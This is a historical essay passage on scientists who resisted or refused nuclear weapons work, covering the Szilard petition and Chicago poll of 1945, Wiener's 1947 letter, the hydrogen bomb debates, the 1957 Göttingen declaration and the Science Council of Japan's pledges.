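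Colleagues pressed Szilard to use official channels, and on 19 July he reluctantly gave the signatures to Compton. Compton passed them to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent them on to General Groves on 25 July, the day the Army issued the order to use the bomb. Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before Hiroshima. Harrison put them in a secret file, and Truman, who was still abroad after the Potsdam conference, never saw them. In 1946 the Interim Committee's secretary, Gordon Arneson, wrote that the petition had not been forwarded because the proper authorities had already settled the question and the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel.

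Szilard later wrote a story in which he stands trial as a war criminal for his work on the bomb. When he offers the petition in his defence, the prosecutor objects that Szilard should have known better than to let the Army deliver it.

Meanwhile, Groves was looking for grounds to act against Szilard. In a letter reproduced in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, he asked Lord Cherwell about a past meeting. Cherwell was Winston Churchill's science adviser and had once employed Szilard. After the war, officials compiled lists that sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates when many had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks the lists were meant for retaliation. His suspicion is reasonable, but the dates do not show why anyone left.

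### The July poll

Compton also had Farrington Daniels, then the Met Lab's director, poll its scientists. Section chiefs showed their groups five options, and each member put the number of their choice in an envelope. About two-thirds of the eligible staff voted. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) gave the date as Thursday 18 July, but that day was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) places the poll before Trinity, the first atomic test, on 16 July, which would make Thursday 12 July more likely.

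| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in making Japan surrender quickly at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
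| Demonstrate the bomb publicly, but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nichols added the first two figures and told Groves that the scientists' papers generally supported the existing plans. In 1960 U.S. News & World Report added the second and third, and found that 72% wanted a demonstration and a renewed chance for Japan to surrender before full use. The dispute is over the meaning of "military demonstration", which Daniels did not define. Some voters may have imagined a bomb dropped on a naval base, and others a bomb dropped on empty ground.

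Nichols's reading is still hard to defend, because the government did not plan the pause that those 69 voters wanted between a demonstration and full use. The result also gave Szilard limited support, since only 13% chose an option that excluded military use altogether.

### Why the dissent failed

The objections came late. According to *The Interim Committee Report*, Stimson told Truman the committee's consensus on 6 June, five days before Franck's group finished. The final petition is dated after the successful Trinity test. Truman had also inherited a project whose leaders expected to use the bomb. Stan Norris, whom Burr quotes, calls Truman's choice "a decision not to override previous plans".

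Officials also had reasons to reject the argument itself. Franck's committee warned that a surprise attack would shock the Soviet Union. According to Burr's summary of Martin Sherwin, Truman and his advisers expected the same shock but drew different conclusions from it. In May, Stimson had thought of the bomb as the "master card" in dealings with Moscow. The committee was also asking a government at war to give up a possible quick victory for a treaty that might never come, and it had little answer to Compton's point about lives. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. If that recollection is accurate, he might well have rejected the petition even if Groves had delivered it promptly.

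Unlike the AI company employees who appealed to the US government in 2026, these scientists could not publish their appeal, because the Espionage Act bound them. Rabinowitch remembered "a kind of soundproof wall" around them, through which they could send messages to Washington but never hear a reaction. Secrecy also kept information from the Chicago scientists. Both the report and the petition cited fear of a German bomb to justify the work on an American one. David Hawkins, the wartime historian of Los Alamos, said in *Always the Target*, published by the American research institute IEER, that the scientists had no idea officials had apparently rejected Germany as a target as early as May 1943.

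Stimson could also cite eminent scientists on his side. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History suggests that the government created the Scientific Panel partly to appease discontented scientists on the project. Arneson's memorandum shows that in practice the panel gave officials a reason to disregard their discontent.

A threat to stop work at the Met Lab probably would not have made much difference, since the reactors at Hanford were already producing plutonium. A walkout at Los Alamos could have delayed the bomb, but Oppenheimer and Teller had kept the petition out of circulation there. Still, the Army was sensitive even to the suggestion of a slowdown. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after Hiroshima, Groves had it reclassified as secret. An officer explained to Szilard that readers might conclude that dissension had slowed the project. The petition stayed secret until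 1958.

### The scientists' movement of 1945–46

After the bombing of Hiroshima revealed the project, its scientists could address the public. In September 1945 a group from the Met Lab, with Franck's committee at its core, founded what became the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Rabinowitch edited it until his death in 1973. Its first chairman was John Simpson, a physicist who had signed the petition. In October Rabinowitch and Simpson published "The Atomic Scientists Speak Up" in Life magazine, arguing that scientists had a moral obligation to warn the public and policymakers about nuclear weapons.

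The scientists' main political fight was over who would run atomic energy in the United States. The War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large role. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago campaigned for a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon that put civilians in charge. Truman signed McMahon's bill in August 1946, creating the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg later chaired the commission for a decade.

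Rabinowitch asked the Army to release the Franck Report in January 1946 as part of this campaign. An officer who handled the request suspected that the scientists wanted to prove they had seen the problems coming. The Army agreed but demanded eight changes. Wellerstein (2012) found in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that several had no technical purpose. For example, the censor cut the statement that the way the bomb first appeared might be of "fateful importance". He also blacked out a sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could not read it until he found an original copy in 2014. The committee had written that it feared a surprise attack might lead other nations to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein was not quite sure of the word "nascent".

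The Bulletin printed the censored report on 1 May 1946, only three months before the McMahon bill became law, so the report probably did little for civilian control. The wartime dissenters contributed more, because they had already worked out their arguments and now had an audience. Legislators had become the scientists' best route to influence, and the scientists used it without refusing to work. Civilian control was a much smaller victory than the international control that Franck's committee had wanted. The United States continued to build bombs under the civilian commission, and by early 1956 it had between 4,000 and 5,000.

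### The forecasts and what happened

Franck's committee was right that secrecy would not preserve the American monopoly for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Stimson held a similar view by 21 September 1945, when he told the Cabinet that "the secret will give itself away", according to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945). He may not have got this from the report, since Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime research, had warned him a year earlier that the monopoly could not last. Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, also credits the committee with recognising that control of nuclear weapons depends on control of the materials for them.

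It was less accurate about the pace of the arms race. The Soviet Union did not draw level in eight or ten years. In 1956 it had about a tenth as many warheads as the United States, and it did not pass the American peak of the mid-1960s until the 1980s. The committee also underestimated the bomb, expecting a weapon equal to 20,000 tons of TNT to be ten years away. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki two months later was about that powerful. *The "Franck Report"*, the edited text, gives the same figure for bombs "at present", so its readers cannot see the error.

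The committee doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. Japan announced its surrender six days after the bombing of Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union had also attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria, and historians still dispute whether the bombs or the Soviet attack mattered more. The committee's hope that Americans might oppose using such a weapon looks too optimistic. Burr mentions church groups and a few commentators among the early critics.

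The Franck Report's most important forecast, that a surprise attack would ruin the chance of an agreement, cannot be tested. International control failed, and Hiroshima spurred on the Soviet programme. Stalin had given the programme low priority before the bombing, but afterwards he put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of it. But the historian David Holloway argues that Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did. Yoshida and von Hippel also doubt that a demonstration would have prevented the arms race, and they think the horror of the two bombings may have created a stronger taboo against nuclear weapons than restraint would have. Von Hippel leaves open whether the race had to grow as large as it did. Stalin died in 1953, and his less paranoid successors were soon talking of "peaceful coexistence", but in 1958 alone the United States added more than 5,000 warheads.

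## Norbert Wiener and the hydrogen bomb refusals, 1947–1952

After the war, American scientists could refuse military work openly, which Rotblat had not been able to do. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who had turned down the Manhattan Project, did so in a letter that the Atlantic Monthly printed in January 1947. Three years later Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, refused to work on the hydrogen bomb and campaigned against it in print. He then returned to Los Alamos and helped build it, a decision he was still explaining decades later.

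### Wiener's letter

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2006), in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, describes the field as a by-product of the Second World War. A researcher working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked for a paper Wiener had written for a government research committee during the war. Wiener (1947), in *A Scientist Rebels*, replied that he could no longer follow the custom of giving scientific information to anyone who seriously asked for it, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that supplying information "is not a necessarily innocent act".

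Wiener argued that scientists who share their results also choose who gets the power those results bring. In his view, the makers of the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He thought that once information about a weapon spread, its use was practically certain, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians without protecting American ones. He also opposed official secrecy, which he expected to make scientists irresponsible and eventually to destroy science. He admitted that censoring his own ideas might look arbitrary, but he would not accept a censorship in which he had no part. In another passage, which Bridger quotes, he wrote that publishing made work available to "the strongest hands", and that he did not like the strongest hands of the time.

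Wiener knew that his refusal would not keep the paper from missile builders, since the government owned it, and he told his correspondent to apply to the government for a copy. He called his protest "pro forma" but was glad of the chance to raise the issue, so he sent the letter to other scientists to help them decide how they would answer similar requests. He made a larger commitment about his future work, saying he did not expect to publish anything more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

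Wiener kept his post at MIT, so his main sacrifice was the research he gave up. Bridger names him and Szilard among a handful of scientists who moved into biology, medicine and other fields further from weapons, and adds that most physicists and chemists rejected such a step. *Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947), published in the Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility". That is fair as far as the missiles are concerned. The letter did make refusal a subject of public argument, but few colleagues followed Wiener's example.

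### The committee's advice against the "Super"

A hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse. Its makers can increase its power almost without limit by adding cheap deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*, Bethe (1950) calculated the effects of a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The radius of severe blast damage grows with the cube root of the power, so it would rise from one mile to ten. The radius of lethal burns grows with the square root and would reach twenty miles or more.

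Physicists had considered a hydrogen bomb since 1942, but hardly anyone worked on it between 1947 and 1949. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, pressed for a crash programme, and the commission asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion. The committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October with eight of its nine members present. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, who had helped write the Franck Report, was abroad. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort but could not conclude that the country should not make it, according to the main history of the episode, Galison and Bernstein's *In Any Light* (1989).

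All eight General Advisory Committee members present opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. The committee (1949) reported that the only way to establish whether a design would work was to build and explode it, though a concerted attempt had a better than even chance of success within five years. The members were not refusing all weapons work, and in the same report they recommended more effort on atomic weapons for the battlefield and a study of how to produce more fissionable material.

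They disagreed over whether the United States should commit unconditionally to not building the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer, James Conant, Lee DuBridge, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith and Oliver Buckley signed the majority statement, which held that a super bomb "should never be produced". They thought it might become a weapon of genocide. They also argued that American atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviet Union built and used a super bomb, and that the United States could set an example of limits on war by not building one.

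Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger moral language but made a weaker commitment. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the President to say publicly that starting to develop it was wrong on ethical principles, and at the same time to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They thought it highly probable that the United States could detect another country's test, even without inspectors. They were proposing a conditional pledge between governments, and did not say what the United States should do if Stalin declined.

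Galison and Bernstein find gaps in both statements. Fermi and Rabi implied that the United States would need a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union built one, yet they also thought atomic bombs sufficient for retaliation. The members also did not explain why they had tolerated slow research on the Super since 1947 but now opposed it. Senator Brien McMahon, who wrote the 1946 law on civilian control, told Truman that he saw no moral difference between one Super that burned 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that did the same. DuBridge answered this kind of argument by saying that if the country's moral position was already bad, the country should not make it worse.

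### Truman's decision and the twelve physicists

The commissioners voted three to two against the bomb in November, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff called a Soviet monopoly on it "intolerable". Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, could not see how anyone could persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950 Truman took seven minutes to approve his advisers' recommendation to go ahead. When the General Advisory Committee heard the news that afternoon, some members asked whether they should resign. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, urged them not to, and they stayed.

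Truman had forbidden government employees and scientific advisers to discuss publicly whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, so resigning would have been one of the few ways they could signal opposition. Several opponents later blamed secrecy for their defeat, but polls only partly support that explanation. In one taken around the time Truman announced his decision, 73% of Americans favoured developing the bomb, although about half wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

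Within days, on 4 February, twelve physicists outside the committee, including Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, issued a statement at the end of an American Physical Society meeting in New York. They wrote that no nation had the right to use the hydrogen bomb, "no matter how righteous its cause". They asked the government to declare that it would never use the bomb first, and said the only justification for developing it was to prevent its use. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed the statement on the same page as Oppenheimer's *Fateful Decision* (1950), a short protest against deciding such questions on secret facts.

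The statement was not a refusal pledge, since none of the twelve signers promised to stay away from the work. A signer who thought of the bomb as a deterrent could have joined the project the next day without contradicting the statement. It also did not change Truman's position. On 9 February he told reporters that the hydrogen bomb required no new approach to the Soviet Union and no commission to review policy, according to the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

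### Hans Bethe's refusal and return

Bethe did not object to the hydrogen bomb at first. He worked on it during the war and took out a patent on it in 1949. That October, Teller visited him in Ithaca, New York, to recruit him, and told colleagues that they could count on Bethe. Bethe seriously considered joining, then talked at length with Weisskopf and the physicist George Placzek about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. Bethe and Weisskopf agreed that even if the United States won, the world that remained would not be the one they wanted to preserve, and Bethe turned Teller down.

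Bethe confirmed the refusal in a letter two weeks after Truman's announcement. He wrote that developing the bomb was morally wrong and bad for national security, and that he would take no part in discussions of it, though he might reconsider if war broke out. Wellerstein (2012), in *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*, says the letter was addressed to Gordon Dean of the Atomic Energy Commission. Galison and Bernstein, who cite a copy in the Los Alamos records, say it was addressed to Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director.

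Meanwhile Bethe argued his case on television, alongside Einstein and Oppenheimer, and in two magazines. The Press (1950) reported in *Hydrogen Bomb* that the Atomic Energy Commission ordered cuts to his article in Scientific American and that the publisher burned 3,000 copies already printed, although the editors did not think the deleted material was secret. In the Bulletin, Bethe wrote that Americans objected to Soviet methods more than to Soviet aims, and would therefore destroy their own case if they won by mass slaughter. He also thought the bomb would weaken the United States, which had more large cities than the Soviet Union, many of them within reach of submarines. He saw deterring the Russians from using theirs as the only valid reason to build it.

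Bethe's exceptions soon became relevant when war broke out in Korea in June 1950, and he agreed to consult on the project. At that point his "chief desire was to clinch the argument that the H-bomb would not work," according to a quotation given by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that probably would work. They proposed compressing the fusion fuel with radiation from an atomic bomb, whereas earlier designs had relied on heating it. Bethe now reasoned that if Americans could do this, so could the Russians, and he committed himself to the work. Even so, he argued in 1952 against the first full test, codenamed Mike, which went ahead on 1 November.

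His return was consistent with his public statements, which had always allowed for a Soviet bomb, but it was harder to reconcile with his moral argument. If a war with hydrogen bombs would destroy everything worth defending, a bomb built for deterrence would be safe only if deterrence never failed, and the United States had not made the no-first-use pledge he wanted.

Bethe was uneasy about having worked on the bomb. In 1968 he said that somebody else would have done the work if he had not, and that this had seemed logical, but "sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist". By 1983 he thought the bomb unnecessary and wished that nobody had invented it. Both remarks appear in the encyclopaedia entry *Bethe, Hans*. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he also played down his role, joking that his main contribution was to tell engineers that an inch is 2.54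 centimetres, not 2.5. Teller, by contrast, praised Bethe's part in the work.

### The case for building it anyway

Teller had believed since 1945 that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, scientists could delay it by some years at most. In a March 1950 article calling physicists "back to the laboratories", he argued that their job was to find out how nature works and how people could use it. He thought the American people and their representatives should decide whether to build or use the bomb. Late in life he made the same point to an interviewer, saying that he was afraid of ignorance.

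Eugene Wigner, who had signed the Szilard petition in 1945, also believed the hydrogen bomb was inevitable, writing that someone would have invented it by 1960 even if Teller had never been born. Ulam saw nothing immoral in calculating physical phenomena. He thought scientists should not start projects that might end horribly, but that once a possibility existed, it was better to find out whether it was real. He thought it conceited to assume that something could not be done because you would not do it yourself, and he preferred that scientists examine such matters rather than demagogues or uninformed politicians. Bridger points out that Ulam's calculations were hardly innocent pure mathematics, since his task was to determine whether a hydrogen bomb would work.

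Bethe answered Teller in a 1996 interview, saying he "would have been happy if we had remained ignorant". This answers the claim that knowledge is always better, but not the fear that the other side would learn first. Niels Bohr, who had warned Rotblat of an arms race, took that fear seriously. The physicist John Wheeler was hesitating over whether to join the project, but he went to Los Alamos after Bohr asked him whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the atomic bomb.

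Bethe had better grounds for disputing that the bomb was inevitable. He wrote *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952) to correct the impression that the work could have gone faster. He called the Teller-Ulam design the product of "a series of accidents" and thought that almost anyone but Teller would have given up after the calculations of 1950. If he was right, Bethe's own refusal made little difference, and Teller was the one person whose refusal might have stopped the American bomb, at least for a time.

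The Soviet Union exploded its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, which seems to favour Wigner, though it does not quite prove that the Soviets would have built one unprompted. Bethe had warned that Truman's announcement would encourage them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that the spy Klaus Fuchs could have passed on only mistaken early ideas about the Super, and that if any secrets did reach Moscow, those who insisted on testing the new design as early as possible were responsible.

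### Did reluctance delay the bomb?

The hydrogen bomb project had trouble finding physicists. On 19 February 1950 the geologist Kirtley Mather (1950) spoke of "an informal vow" by some scientists to do no research whose basic purpose was destruction, and said that the Atomic Energy Commission was finding recruitment extremely difficult. He disapproved of the vow because he thought Soviet scientists would carry on regardless. In March Bradbury listed Richard Feynman as "pretty definitely 'no'" and thought that Julian Schwinger would come only if Conant, the president of Harvard, indicated that it was appropriate. A year later Wheeler set up a branch of the project at Princeton because, he told Lawrence, the men would not come to the work. He tried again to recruit Feynman, citing at least a 40% chance of war by September, but Feynman declined.

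Conscience was not the only reason scientists stayed away. Universities were unwilling to release their best people, and Feynman already planned to spend a year in Brazil. But the project's leaders believed the objectors influenced others. Bradbury complained of the lack of enthusiasm among Oppenheimer, Bethe, Weisskopf "and others whom they influence". Strauss planned to show Bethe parts of Fuchs's confession, hoping to change his mind and, through him, the minds of other physicists. These reactions are good evidence that a respected scientist's refusal can make it easier for colleagues to stay away, even without a pledge.

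More recruits would have spent 1950 on a design that did not work. Calculations by Ulam and Fermi that year indicated that the fusion reaction would die out. The design also needed so much tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen made in reactors, that Dean told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 atomic bombs. Bethe was asked at the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance whether there had been any delay (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). He said he did not think so, and that when Truman gave the order there had been "no clear technical program that could be followed".

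Teller disagreed, regarding the new design as a natural outgrowth of earlier work that a larger effort could have produced sooner. He testified that with Oppenheimer's moral support in 1945, the country could have had the bomb about four years earlier. Both men had reasons for their versions, since Bethe was defending Oppenheimer and Los Alamos, and Teller was defending his long campaign for more resources. Galison and Bernstein note the irony that Teller's opponents stressed his genius while he insisted that his discovery was an obvious next step.

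The dates suggest that any delay after Truman's order was short. Teller and Ulam reported their idea in March 1951, fourteen months after the order, and the Mike test followed twenty months later. The advisory committee had estimated that a concerted effort had little better than even odds of success within five years, and Mike came after three. A larger staff might have exposed the faults in the old design sooner, but nobody can say whether that would have led to the new idea earlier. The neglect of 1947–49 probably caused a longer delay, but it was a matter of priorities rather than refusal. By Teller's count, three senior physicists spent a total of eleven months on the Super in those years.

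### The price of opposition and the historians' verdict

Oppenheimer, who had given advice and stayed in his post, fared worse than Bethe, who had refused. In 1952 several scientists who favoured the bomb lobbied Truman not to reappoint Oppenheimer to the advisory committee, and the chemist Kenneth Pitzer told the FBI that Oppenheimer had persuaded others not to work on it. Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge all left that summer when their terms ended. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed an exchange from the 1954 hearing in which a lawyer confronted Oppenheimer with the sentence that a super bomb "should never be produced". The commission ruled him a security risk. Bethe kept his access to secret work and later, as one of President Eisenhower's science advisers, pressed for a nuclear test ban. Many physicists shunned Teller for testifying against Oppenheimer.

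Galison and Bernstein doubt that the scientists' arguments on either side decided anything in 1950. Truman and Acheson had their own reasons for wanting the bomb, and the two historians call the decision "virtually inevitable". They also reject the familiar account of two fixed camps, since Fermi, Oppenheimer, Rabi and Lawrence all changed their positions, some more than once. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States had missed a chance to head off the race. The Soviet hydrogen bomb came twenty months after the first American one that an aircraft could carry, so waiting would have been less dangerous than Strauss and Teller believed. In November 1952 the United States also tested an atomic bomb about forty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which strengthens the advisory committee's claim that the country could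 retaliate without a Super.

Bridger observes that scientists of this generation treated weapons work as a matter of individual conscience. Bethe consulted his friends, but he made his own decisions to refuse and then to return. Nobody asked the twelve physicists to promise one another that they would stay out, a pledge that eighteen West German scientists made publicly in 1957.

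## Collective refusals in West Germany and Japan

On 12 April 1957, eighteen West German nuclear scientists declared that none of them would take any part in making, testing or using atomic weapons. They made this pledge together and in public, whereas Hans Bethe had individually refused to work on the hydrogen bomb and later changed his mind. Japanese scientists had gone further in 1950, when the Science Council of Japan, which represents them, declared that they would never do research for war. No West German government ever asked the eighteen to break their pledge, but Japan's defence ministry has been offering universities research money since 2015.

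### From a private letter to a public declaration

In the Paris treaties of October 1954, West Germany promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its own soil. When the treaties came into force the following May, West German physicists could begin building reactors, which Allied law had forbidden. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer made Franz Josef Strauss minister for atomic affairs, and a commission of experts advised Strauss. Otto Hahn, the chemist who had co-discovered nuclear fission, was one of its deputy chairmen. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker sought a place in its working group on nuclear physics so that he would hear immediately about any military plans.

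Strauss let the physicists see, over wine after the group's meetings, that he wanted West Germany to have atomic weapons. He became defence minister in October 1956, and Werner Heisenberg and Hahn began to worry that the government might use the reactor centre it was planning at Karlsruhe for weapons work. Both men, like Weizsäcker, had belonged to the wartime German uranium project, which Rotblat had feared would give Hitler a bomb. Historians still argue over whether its members were unwilling or unable to build one. In 1956, Heisenberg and Hahn did not want to wait until the government asked them to work on weapons, because they thought refusing a direct request would make them look like traitors.

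They first wrote privately to Strauss and the new atomic minister, Siegfried Balke, on 19 November. They said that nuclear arms for the Bundeswehr, the West German armed forces, would endanger Germany and benefit nobody, and that none of them would help produce such weapons. They asked for a binding assurance that their fears were groundless, and warned that they would have to speak out publicly if the government intended to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

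Strauss received the physicists on 29 January 1957. He berated them, threatened them with the treason law, and then told them the government did not want a national bomb either. He wanted a large nuclear force for NATO's European members, because he expected the Americans to leave Europe one day. Weizsäcker wrote that the physicists went away silenced but not convinced. They disagreed about what to do next. Hans Kopfermann, Wolfgang Gentner, Otto Haxel and Heinz Maier-Leibnitz thought the letter was enough, and did not want to meddle in political problems whose consequences they could not judge.

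Adenauer unintentionally ended the disagreement on 5 April, when he told the press that tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons were basically just "a further development of artillery" and that German troops had to have the newest types. VDW (2024), an association of German scientists, quotes the remark at length. The physicists were furious. Some thought Adenauer didn't know what radioactivity does, and others thought he was deliberately misleading the public. The next day, Weizsäcker and Walther Gerlach, who chaired the federation of German physical societies, happened to be selecting scholarship students together, and they agreed on a public reply. Weizsäcker drafted it in consultation with Heisenberg. Kopfermann, Haxel and Maier-Leibnitz now signed, as did Max Born, who had refused any part in wartime bomb work. Gentner was not among the signatories. On the morning of 12 April, Hahn had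 the text telephoned to a news agency and a leading newspaper.

### What the eighteen endorsed

In the first half of the declaration, the scientists corrected Adenauer on the physics. They wrote that each tactical bomb or shell had an effect similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb, and that such weapons were "small" only compared with hydrogen bombs. One hydrogen bomb could make an area the size of the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, temporarily uninhabitable. Radioactivity from several could probably kill the whole West German population, and the scientists knew of no technical way to protect large numbers of people.

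The political half was more cautious than its reputation suggests. The signers sided with the West against communism, and in the University of Göttingen's English translation they "do not deny" that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace. But they did not trust that fear to work forever, and thought the danger would be deadly if it failed. They claimed no competence to advise the great powers, but thought a small country like West Germany would protect itself best by voluntarily giving up nuclear weapons of every kind. They followed this with the refusal and an offer to keep helping with the peaceful use of atomic energy.

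The signers went on to give a better reason, which was that each additional nuclear-armed country would make a nuclear war more likely. Even someone who accepts American nuclear weapons could oppose West German ones on that ground. Without it, a critic could object that the signers wanted American bombs to protect West Germany while it avoided the moral responsibility of having its own.

The signers' motives were mixed. The political scientist Robert Lorenz, in a doctoral study of the declaration, treats it partly as public relations for nuclear physics and describes the signers as "a blocked elite" without representation in the government. Heisenberg, for instance, had spent months trying to get the national reactor centre for Munich before Adenauer chose Karlsruhe. The declaration's closing promise to support peaceful atomic energy also protected the signers' own field. But professional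 frustration doesn't explain why they had made the same refusal five months earlier in a private letter, which could bring them no publicity.

### The government's reply

Adenauer answered the same afternoon that he was responsible for policy and that the scientists' advice to a small country had nothing to do with scientific knowledge. He was right that the advice was political, but he did not dispute what the scientists had written about the weapons. Strauss called the declaration a reckless experiment by people who knew too little about military affairs and did not have to defend Europe against a Soviet attack. He also said the government had made no preparations to produce nuclear weapons.

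The uproar astonished the scientists, who had not expected to be drawn into a party dispute. Weizsäcker, Gerlach and Wilhelm Walcher felt obliged to explain that nobody had asked them to build a bomb and that they had been thinking of the future.

Adenauer wanted to settle the matter before the federal election in September. On 17 April he and his colleagues met five of the signers and agreed on a joint statement. The government repeated that it would not produce nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask German scientists to work on them. In return the scientists joined Adenauer in calling for general, controlled disarmament, and stated that their main aim had not been to keep West Germany alone out of a common disaster. Early in May, at a secret conference, the government accepted an American proposal to equip NATO countries with launchers for nuclear warheads that would stay under American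 control. Adenauer's party and its Bavarian ally then won an absolute majority in the election. Despite the threat of treason charges in January, there is no sign that any signer lost a post.

### Did the declaration keep West Germany non-nuclear?

West Germany had renounced the production of atomic weapons two and a half years before the scientists' declaration, as a condition of rearming within the Western alliance. Its allies kept troops in the country and set up an agency to check that it complied. Because the renunciation came first, it is hard to credit the scientists with keeping the country free of atomic weapons, as some admirers do. In the account given by Ossietzky (2017), a German political magazine, a broad peace movement grew up with the scientists' support, the government's plan failed, and Germany stayed without atomic weapons, apart from its share in NATO's.

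The renunciation covered only production on German soil, so West Germany could still help make a bomb abroad or obtain one from an ally. Strauss explored the first possibility after the declaration. In November 1957 he and the French and Italian defence ministers agreed to cooperate on weapons research, including nuclear research, and the following April they agreed to share the cost of a uranium enrichment plant in France. Charles de Gaulle ended the arrangement after returning to power in France in June 1958. Historians dispute how close it would have brought West Germany to a bomb.

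The declaration had more influence on public debate. The University of Göttingen describes it as a forerunner of the "fight the nuclear death" movement of 1958, which the Social Democrats and the trade unions backed. The movement failed to stop the Bundestag, the West German parliament, which voted on 25 March 1958 to arm the Bundeswehr with the most modern weapons unless the powers reached a disarmament agreement. Nuclear training began that spring, and by the summer of 1963 the Bundeswehr had short-range missiles that could carry only nuclear warheads, though the United States kept control of the warheads. This outcome was much closer to what Strauss had wanted than to what the eighteen had urged, which was for their country to give up possessing atomic weapons of any kind.

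The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed the gap that the 1954 promise had left. West Germany signed it in 1969 and ratified it in 1975, committing itself not to make nuclear weapons anywhere or accept them, or control over them, from anyone. The superpowers had drafted the treaty with West Germany in mind, and a new government in Bonn wanted better relations with the East. In 1990, Helmut Kohl's government renewed the commitment for a united Germany.

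The scientists' contribution was to make the government repeat its promise publicly in an election year. Weizsäcker later said the aim was to create an atmosphere in which nobody could seriously consider a national bomb. They may have helped to do that, but alliance politics would probably have prevented a West German bomb even without them.

After a ten-year ban on applied nuclear physics, eighteen signatories were enough to include most of West Germany's senior figures in the field, who ran the institutes, advised the ministry and taught the next generation. The American pledge against SDI money, by contrast, needed thousands of signatures to look like the view of a profession. A West German government that wanted a national bomb would have had to start without the eighteen. It might still have found people, since Kurt Diebner and Erich Bagge, two other veterans of the wartime project,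 had not signed.

But this scarcity gave them power only over a German-built bomb, which the 1954 treaties already ruled out. NATO's plan relied on American warheads, and the enrichment plant would have been in France, with French scientists to run it. Scarcity mattered more for publicity, because Adenauer could not easily find other German physicists to tell the public that tactical weapons were harmless. The eighteen also achieved the narrower aim of staying out of the work themselves, since the government had now said it would not ask them to take part.

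### The Science Council of Japan's promise

The Science Council of Japan began work in 1949 as a state body with guaranteed independence. By 2017 its 210 members represented about 840,000 researchers in every field, including the humanities. In 1950, out of remorse for scientists' part in Japan's war effort, the Council expressed a "firm determination" that they would never engage in research for war. It renewed the promise in 1967, after it emerged that the American military had helped the Physical Society of Japan pay for a conference (The Japan Times, 2017).

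This promise was much broader than the German one, since it ruled out research for any military purpose, not just work on one kind of weapon. It was also weaker, because the Council spoke for hundreds of thousands of people who had not signed it, whereas each of the eighteen had answered for himself, and because the Council could not punish anyone who ignored it. For decades, most academics gave up little by keeping the promise, because the defence ministry offered them no open grant programme. The 1967 affair suggests that some physicists were willing to take military money when it was available.

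In 2015 the ministry began funding basic research with possible defence uses. The scheme's budget was ¥300 million in its first year and ¥600 million in its second. In 2017 the government raised it to ¥11 billion, according to another article in The Japan Times (2017).

The Science Council of Japan set up a committee on military research in May 2016 and adopted the *Statement on Research for Military Security* on 24 March 2017. The statement reaffirmed the promises of 1950 and 1967, which had come from guilt about the war. Its main argument, as the Science Council of Japan (2018) summarised it, was now that military research was in tension with academic freedom and the healthy development of scholarship. The Council did not tell universities to refuse military research funding. Univ Journal, a higher-education news site, reported that the draft asked universities to set up technical and ethical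 reviews of such projects, and academic societies to write guidelines for their fields.

The ministry replies that outside experts choose the projects, officials do not interfere in the research and scientists are free to publish. That meets part of the objection, but the ministry still chooses the themes and funds the work in the hope that it will help future defence research.

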